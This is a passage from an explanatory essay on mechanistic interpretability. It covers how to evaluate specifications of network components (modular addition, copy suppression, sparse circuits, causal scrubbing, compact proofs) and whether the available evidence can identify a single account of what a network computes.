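cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and then scores each possible answer c by how well it matches:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over only five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and each αₖ is a fitted constant. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. If the five constants are equal, the contributions for 100 + 20 are:

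| Frequency | Right answer, 7 | Wrong answer, 8 | Wrong answer, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 alone could hardly tell 7 from 15. The other frequencies separate them, which is why the network needs several.

With five constants, the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores (113 answers for each of 12,769 pairs). Inside the network, the weights that convert MLP activations into scores also matched ten sine and cosine patterns, with an error of less than 0.55%. The predicted sines and cosines explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations along the corresponding directions. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly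 improved it.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced the network's scores with the formula's. The average error on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula is therefore slightly better at addition than the network, and the 5% of the variation it misses includes something that slightly reduces the network's accuracy. An exact replacement would have reproduced that effect, so a replacement that improves performance must differ from the original.

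The operating range is unusually clear because there are only 12,769 inputs, and a computer can check them all. But the formula does not describe every network that learns the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that other researchers named the formula's method the "clock" and found networks that used a different method, the "pizza", or several methods at once.

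### A head that suppresses copying

Later in 2023, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues tried to specify what one attention head in a real language model, GPT-2 Small, does on ordinary web text. Their rule for head 7 in layer 10 is that if the earlier layers are already predicting a token that appears earlier in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's score. For instance, if a passage mentions Berlin and the earlier layers predict "Berlin" as the next word, the head lowers the score of "Berlin". They called this *copy suppression*. It helps the model because other heads copy words from the context too readily.

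To test the rule, they kept only the part of the head's output that the rule accounts for and replaced the rest with averages. They measured how far this moved the model's predictions and compared it with removing the head's variation altogether:

share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with the rule) / (change with the head ablated)

The copy suppression rule accounted for 76.9% of this head's effect, leaving nearly a quarter unexplained, even though the team had chosen the head because it seemed to have one main function. The result is impressive mainly because the rule applies across a wide range of inputs. Earlier studies had examined the head only on narrow tasks, where it appeared to push the model away from the right answer, and copy suppression explains why.

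### What "98% recovered" can hide

Researchers often score a replacement by *loss recovered*, which places it on a scale between the network with the component removed and the intact network:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − replaced loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

The loss is the average prediction error per token, measured here in nats (units based on natural logarithms). Suppose that the intact model has a loss of 3.0, that removing the component raises it to 10, and that putting the specification in the component's place gives 3.14:

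(10 − 3.14) / (10 − 3.0) = 0.98

Replacing the component with the specification raises the model's loss by 0.14 nats, which is a large increase even though the specification may seem to capture 98% of what the component does. Language models improve slowly as they grow. If each doubling in size lowers the loss by 0.07 nats, the model now performs like one a quarter of its size. Sharkey and colleagues describe a real case, in which a GPT-4 autoencoder worsened the model as much as a tenfold cut in training compute would.

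The percentage also depends on how much damage the ablation does. The same replacement can earn very different scores:

| Ablated loss | Replaced loss | Original loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.14 | 3.0 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.14 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 3.2 | 3.14 | 3.0 | 30% |

Zero ablation of a component with a large constant output might give the result in the first row, while mean ablation might give the result in the second.

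An average over all tokens can also hide a complete failure on rare ones. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data. If a replacement raised the loss on those tokens by 5 nats and changed nothing else, the average would rise by only 0.0065 nats. The replacement would score 99.9% on the measure in the first row, even though the model would be useless in Arabic.

Better reporting would mostly fix this problem. The extra loss in nats, broken down by kind of text, is much more informative than the percentage of loss recovered. Comparing the model's predictions before and after the replacement, as the copy-suppression study did, also helps, because two models can have the same loss and make different mistakes. Nanda and colleagues' formula would score slightly over 100% on loss recovered, which shows that the measure tracks performance rather than similarity to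 the original.

### Networks trained to be readable

The copy-suppression rule left some behavior unexplained partly because ordinary networks spread each job over many weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, so a researcher can hope to list them all.

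OpenAI researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of nodes (single neurons and channels) that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is positive on either kind of opening mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head near the end of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes.

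A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a simple list has one open bracket and an average of 0.1, while a nested list has two and an average of 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has dropped to 0.1, so we would expect the model to wrongly close it with a single bracket.

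The model did make this mistake on long lists, even with all its other nodes intact, and the errors followed the strength of the averaged signal. The circuit also implies that stray open brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list twice, and this worked too. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. These results are better evidence than the circuit's small size, because the researchers used the specification to find failures that nobody would have guessed from the model's normal behaviour.

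The method still applies to only a narrow range of cases. The two neurons and two attention channels in the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about a day each. Such models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability.

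Researchers have since applied the approach to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in a dense Pythia model used as a control.

### Causal scrubbing

Fixing every node outside a circuit at its average activation tests whether the circuit is sufficient, but not whether the descriptions of the nodes inside it are right, because those nodes keep their full activations and may carry more information than the researcher thinks. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require some form of *causal scrubbing*, a method Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022.

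The method tests a hypothesis about what information each part of the network carries. If the hypothesis is right, nothing else about the input should matter to that part. Working back from the output, the experimenter replaces each part's activation with its activation on a random input that matches the original on that information. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get activations from any input. All the replacements are made together, and the hypothesis passes if the network performs about as well on average as it did before them.

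In the adding network, the hypothesis might be that one component holds a + b and a separate path carries c. On the input (1, 2, 3), the component's activation could be replaced with its activation on (2, 1, 9), where a + b is also 3, and the path's activation with its activation on (8, 5, 3), where c is also 3. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should still output 6 after both replacements. Scrubbing keeps every variable named in the hypothesis fixed and randomises everything else.

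For the quotation circuit, the test would replace the second neuron's activation with its activation on any other program in which a string opened with the same kind of quotation mark. If the neuron also encoded something else, such as the string's length, and the model used that information, the model's performance would drop.

Scrubbing requires a hypothesis about the whole computation, because anything left out gets a random value. But a hypothesis that every part carries all the information in the input permits no replacements, so it passes perfectly and explains nothing. A score is therefore informative only alongside some measure of how much the hypothesis simplifies the network. The test also averages over sampled inputs, so it can miss rare failures.

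### Explanations that shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) dealt with both problems by turning explanations into mathematical proofs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

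The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. When a number goes up by 1, its share of attention grows by a factor of about 3.44. If the input is 30, 20, 20, 20, practically all the attention goes to 30. If it is 30, 29, 29, 29, the share for 30 is only

3.44 / (3.44 + 3) ≈ 0.53

and the right answer has a narrow lead. Copying also becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but sequences made up entirely of such small numbers are only about 0.01% of the total.

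A proof in this setting is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. One can always get the exact figure by running the network on every input, which requires no understanding. An explanation allows shortcuts. For example, the team proved that if a network of this design is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the others. The shortcuts make the calculation much cheaper, but weaken the guarantee:

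| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network's paths and check simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to the most harmful values possible, instead of the average or random values used in an ordinary ablation. The gap between 70.2% and 99.92% measures how much the proof has to assume because the explanation leaves it out, not how badly the network performs. In networks that fitted the explanation more closely, proofs of the same length gave stronger guarantees.

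*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to score any explanation of a mechanism on accuracy and simplicity. This closes the loophole in causal scrubbing, because a vague explanation gives no usable guarantee and one that merely restates the network does not shorten the proof.

The drawback is that small unexplained errors add up quickly. Suppose 100 parts each have an unexplained error of up to 0.1. If the errors are independent, their total will typically be around 1 or less. But unless a proof can rule out the errors all having the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny networks. When they simplified several weight matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation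 for why the errors don't accumulate.

Researchers have since written such proofs for modular addition and for more general group operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand.

### A tolerance for real language models

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked for less and got a guarantee for layers of an actual language model. They studied sparse autoencoders and *transcoders*, small networks with sparse features that take the input of an MLP layer and imitate its output. A transcoder T is a written replacement for the layer, and the natural question is how far the two can differ. Ladner and Althoff call them δ-equivalent over a set of inputs if, for every x in the set and every number in the output,

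|MLP(x) − T(x)| ≤ δ

The set is the operating range and δ is the tolerance. Here the set contained the activations from rephrasing a sentence, for instance with synonyms, and all the points between them. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound on the required δ, and a verification program proves an upper bound.

For the autoencoder on layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical proven error was below 1, about as much as the rephrasing changed the activations. The errors were larger in later layers, and Ladner and Althoff think they were too large there for meaningful interpretation. The worst errors that the search found also grew, so the increase was not an artefact of a cautious proof.

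Retraining an autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proven error by about 90% and left fewer features active. But only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when the sentence was rephrased. Some of that instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed for 21% of sentences when one word was replaced with a synonym. The guarantees cover one layer at a time because the verification programs cannot yet handle a whole language model.

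Choosing the tolerance in advance matters as much as proving it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four pass marks before analysing a transformer with 104,448 parameters that checks whether brackets match. The specification was an annotated version of the trained model's own weights, with a role assigned to each part:

| What had to match | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions and those of the exact algorithm | average difference below 0.0001 nats | missed, at 1.74 times the limit |
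| Weights | mean squared error below 0.001 | passed by construction |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching a component | correlation above 0.99 | passed by mathematical identity |
| Predicted and measured losses after ablation | correlation above 0.99 | passed by mathematical identity |

McCann acknowledges that only the first was a real test. The others could not have missed the thresholds set in advance, because the specification had the same weights as the model and the method for predicting interventions was bound to agree with the measurements. When McCann applied the tests to copies trained from other random starts, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, well below the threshold.

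The marks did show that one tool was faulty. McCann had planned to predict the effects of patching with a common approximation that uses the slope of the loss at the current activation. In three of five trained models, its predictions were negatively correlated with the measured effects. Without a numerical standard, an analyst could easily have kept using it.

### Whether large models allow short specifications

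All the networks with a nearly complete specification are tiny or specially trained. A frontier language model may have no short description at all. Gao and colleagues say that capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

Biologists made the same objection to Lazebnik, that a cell is too complex for engineering methods. Lazebnik first answered that a method that fails on a radio is unlikely to do better on something more complicated, which is a good argument against relying on ablations. The second answer was that complexity is partly a matter of ignorance, since the inside of a radio bewilders a biologist but not an engineer, and engineers design and test whole aircraft on computers. This is less convincing for neural networks, because people built radios and aircraft from separate parts with known values, and training does not require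 a network's parts to stay separate.

A more modest reply is that one part of a system can have an exact description even if the whole has none. The formula for the filter holds whether or not anyone understands the rest of the radio. The repression equation predicts the activity of one gene in a cell that nobody can specify in full. Similarly, the claim that a channel carries the type of quotation mark in Python strings, to within a stated error, could be true of a model whose other abilities are not understood. Such a description must include the range over which it holds, and it does not cover the channel's other connections.

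Such accounts do not automatically combine into an account of the whole model. Errors that are harmless in each part may accumulate, as in Gross and colleagues' proofs, and an exact description of one route does not show whether the model has another. These limits are acceptable for explaining how a model closes strings, but not for showing that a model never deceives its users, because that claim covers every route.

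Gao and colleagues propose applying the modest version to ordinary models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate each model's activations into the other's, so that changing a well-understood channel in the sparse model also changes the dense model. When they switched the quotation channel from double to single this way, the dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that marks lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect. They suggest training such a pair on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal.

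## Whether the evidence picks out one account

A description of a component can be accurate over its stated range while a different description is just as accurate there. Evidence *identifies* an account if it fits no other account under consideration. Statisticians use the same idea for unknown quantities. A model with parameters θ is identifiable if

θ ≠ θ′ implies P(data | θ) ≠ P(data | θ′)

which means that different parameter values always give the possible data different probabilities. For example, an experiment that reveals only the sum of two numbers identifies the sum but neither number. In their paper on dead salmon, Méloux and colleagues argue that a lack of identifiability is the main reason why explanations of networks often change with the dataset or fail on new inputs.

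### Two alarms that pass the same tests

Imagine a refrigerator alarm that should sound below 2 degrees or above 8. One unit, L, is 1 when the refrigerator is too cold and 0 otherwise. Another, H, is 1 when it is too warm. Circuit A sounds the alarm if at least one unit is on, and circuit B sounds it if exactly one is on:

A = L + H − LH

B = L + H − 2LH

| Test | L | H | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
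| 1 degree | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 degrees | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 degree, L set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 degrees, H set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 degrees, with L's state from 1 degree | 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 | 0 |

The circuits differ only by LH, which is zero unless both units are on. No temperature is both too low and too high, and setting a unit to zero cannot switch it on, so the circuits agree at every temperature and after every zero ablation. The last test, an interchange intervention, separates them because it turns both units on. Until someone runs it, A and B belong to the same *equivalence class*, the set of accounts that the available tests cannot distinguish.

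The difference matters only when the refrigerator malfunctions. If a fault kept L on, circuit B would fall silent just as the food became too warm.

### Every account of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the accounts that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

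They searched in two ways. First, they looked for circuits that give the right outputs by themselves, and then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 accounts in total. Second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that act as its variables under interchange interventions. They tried two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed and found 159 ways to assign variables to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula.

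One circuit can have many readings, depending on which activations we count as "true". Suppose a neuron outputs 0, 1 or 2 when none, one or both of its inputs are on. The neuron computes OR if we count everything above 0.5 as true, and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Both readings are acceptable as long as we interpret the later neurons consistently with the reading we chose.

The totals exaggerate the problem somewhat. A circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit, and the same algorithm in a different place counts as a new account. Each account also had to pass only the tests used in its own search, and requiring both kinds of test might eliminate many. But two incompatible accounts with perfect scores are enough to establish the main result, and the search found far more. Preferring the simplest account did not narrow them to one.

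Wider networks allowed more accounts. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The numbers fell as networks were trained on more logic gates at once, up to about four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do far more tasks, so it is unclear which effect would dominate.

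Méloux and colleagues could not search all of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Three accounts of combining shuffles

Two research teams explained the same kind of network differently, though neither set out to find a rival account. The network's task generalises the remainder arithmetic that Nanda and colleagues studied to *groups*. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five objects. The network has to multiply two shuffles, a and b, which means outputting the single shuffle, ab, that has the same effect as both together.

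Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. One can write each shuffle as a 5-by-5 table of zeros and ones, so that multiplying two tables combines the shuffles. The sum of a table's diagonal, called its trace, is the number of objects that stay in place. The network they examined most closely used a 4-by-4 version, ρ, whose trace is one lower. The account gives each possible answer c the score

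score(c) = trace[ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)]

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. For the right answer, all five objects end up where they started and the score is 4. The closest wrong answers leave three objects in place and score 2.

Three results supported this account. These scores, together with a simpler signal for whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output. Removing the directions that carry ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.8 expected from guessing. Replacing the relevant neurons with the exact entries of the matrices lowered the loss by 70%.

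Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the even-or-odd signal. They noticed that nearly every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, each shared by all the shuffles in a *coset*, such as the set of all shuffles that move object 1 to position 5.

Their account works by cancellation. Suppose that one shuffle moves object 1 to position k, and the next moves whatever is in position m to position 5. Together they move object 1 to position 5 exactly when k = m. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

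| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number for m | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero only when k = m. The neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so when it is active, object 1 has not gone to position 5. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active when the sum is negative. Checking all 25 pairs of object and position in this way is enough to identify any shuffle.

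The output scores do not distinguish the two accounts, because the number of objects that ab and c send to the same position is always one more than the trace. That number is 5 for the right answer and 3 for the closest wrong ones. Stander and colleagues therefore intervened inside the network. They reported that the results matched the coset account, and that the matrix account did not predict one of them. Replacing each neuron's rule, max(0, x), with the absolute value |x| cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

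Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on networks that add numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. Because 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller groups from which to build useful cosets, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks. The interventions still had the same effects:

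| Intervention | Accuracy, five-object shuffles | Accuracy, addition with 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Use the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Replacing max(0, x) with |x| approximately doubles the scores in these networks, because max(0, x) = (x + |x|)/2 and the x/2 terms roughly cancel across neurons. Doubling the scores lowers the loss of any network that is already nearly always right.

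Wu and colleagues then found structure that both teams had missed. Each neuron's input weights fit both earlier descriptions, since they are combinations of the entries of ρ and are constant on cosets. Both facts follow if the matrices only rearrange a small set of vectors. For shuffles of four objects, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, which each shuffle rotates or reflects onto itself. For five objects, they can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The new account assigns every ordered pair of vectors to one neuron, or to several jointly, and specifies how the neurons' weights are related.

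This also explained why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' results learned one kind of 4-by-4 matrix much more often than another. The smallest suitable set for the common kind has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons, while the rare kind needs 10 vectors and at least 100 neurons.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used Gross and colleagues' method of turning an explanation into a guarantee of accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the account exactly, then calculated how far the right answer's score leads the others in that network and how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. In Wu and colleagues' own account, the scores depend only on how c relates to ab, so checking the idealised network on one pair of shuffles covers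 all 14,400 pairs.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy over 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Rearranged vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

They gave no separate figure for the matrix account, which does not specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was near 100% for roughly half the networks and zero for the rest. Many of the networks at zero visibly departed from the new account, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors.

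The dispute depended on two results. The test with 53 showed that the interventions were poor evidence for cosets in particular, and the proofs showed that the new account captures enough of many networks to guarantee what they do. The coset account's zero is weaker evidence against it because, as Wu and colleagues point out, turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic. They claim to understand only about half of their networks, although every network they examined fitted both earlier descriptions of single neurons.

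### Features that depend on the autoencoder

For sparse autoencoders, the corresponding problem is whether a different autoencoder would find the same features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Leask and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and found that about a third of them captured information the smaller one had missed. They also found that features of larger autoencoders could be split into combinations of other features.

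The splitting is a bigger problem than the missing features for anyone who treats a feature as a basic unit, because a single feature in one autoencoder is a combination of features in another. Missing features alone would not be very worrying, since a less detailed autoencoder would leave some out, just as a simpler map omits some streets.

Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that even autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same model and data, can learn substantially different features from different random starts. The measured difference depends on what counts as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows their approach, requires a cosine similarity above 0.7, so two matching directions can be up to about 45 degrees apart. For its stricter count, the weights that determine when the features are active must also match.

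In Gerasimov and colleagues' study of 96 autoencoders, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The unstable features, those that failed to reappear, spanned a region of activation space that was much more consistent across runs than the features themselves. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one autoencoder worked nearly as well on another.

A plane shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) along two perpendicular directions, d₁ and d₂. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees gives u = (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and v = (d₁ − d₂)/√2, and the same activation is

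3d₁ + 1d₂ ≈ 2.83u + 1.41v

If two pairs of directions fit the activations equally well, the random start can determine which pair training finds. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data whose true features they knew. When those features lay in a small subspace, the autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

In GPT-2, the shared region is large. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable features spanned 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% to 81% for stable features. Two regions of that size would overlap considerably by chance, so the result shows only roughly where the unstable features lie. Hu and colleagues conclude from it that if a description changes between random starts, researchers should look for a broader one that does not.

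### Stating what the evidence leaves open

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state three things with every interpretability claim: the *estimand*, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question; the set of interventions the claim covers; and the equivalence class, so that readers know which other accounts remain possible.

For a claim about refusal, the quantity to estimate might be how much a model's refusal rate changes when an experimenter sets one layer's activations to a chosen value. Data showing only that the activations predict refusal would not identify that quantity.

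An equivalence class has been compared to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. The inputs matter too, since no method can separate concepts that always occur together in them.

For the refrigerator alarm, a careful claim would be that the circuit combines L and H by some rule that gives the right output unless both are on. For unstable autoencoder features, it would describe a subspace, not individual directions. The group networks are a harder case, because Stander and colleagues could have listed the matrix account as a rival but not the account with rearranged vectors, which nobody had yet thought of. A proof can sometimes describe a whole equivalence class without listing its members, for instance by showing that a method recovers features up to their order and scale. Such proofs rely on assumptions about the data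 that may not hold for a language model.

In a related proposal, Lin and Liu ask researchers to state whether their claim is causal, name the strategy meant to identify the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. One assumption of activation patching is that the patch does not work through a normally dormant route. Makelov and colleagues showed how this assumption can fail.

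To support the proposal, Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section devoted to identification assumptions. This is weak evidence because the two coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen such a section in the main text. A separate audit of ten papers searched the main texts and also found no dedicated section, though six of the papers partly discussed the assumptions. That audit had one coder and a hand-picked sample, so neither audit shows how common the omission is.

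The proposal does not depend on those counts, and it might have helped in the group dispute. If Stander and colleagues had written down their assumption that only a coset algorithm would respond this way to their interventions, an obvious test would have been to try the same interventions on a network that cannot use cosets.

### Whether one account has to be true

Pragmatists hold that an account is good enough if it lets people predict and control what they need to. Méloux and colleagues take this view in the dead-salmon paper, treating explanations as useful models with measurable uncertainty. Realists hold that there is a fact about which algorithm a network runs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the *ur-explanation*.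 An account is faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the real ones.

The alarm example supports the realists in one respect. The alarm is wired as either circuit A or circuit B, even if nobody has run the test that separates them. A pragmatist can ignore the difference only after deciding that a stuck sensor doesn't matter. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about pragmatic research on language models, where a method that works on a convenient test may fail elsewhere. They see causal inference as a way to work out when a method's success should carry over to other settings.

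The XOR networks are harder for realists. Researchers know every weight, so the thousands of accounts summarise the same known arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition rules some out, since describing a neuron as outputting 0, 1 or 2 matches its activations better than describing it as OR or AND. But if matching activations were the only criterion, the best account would be a full copy of the network, which explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what they describe, and someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter account.

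In the group networks, the pragmatist's answer depends on the purpose. All three accounts predict the right shuffle, as would a table of answers, but only the account with rearranged vectors has worked for guaranteeing accuracy faster than running every input. Realists can point out that later work produced an account that explains why both earlier teams saw what they did, as one would expect if there were a real algorithm to find. But that account fits only some of the networks, so any fact about the algorithm is about a particular network rather than the task.

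Realists and pragmatists are closest on accounts that no experiment could separate. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which use different quantities to describe a system but predict the same motion. Similarly, the two pairs of directions in the plane describe every activation and intervention equally well if activity favours neither pair and later layers use the plane as a whole. A realist can then say that the fact concerns the plane, and a pragmatist can say that either pair will do, but they would make the same predictions about the network.
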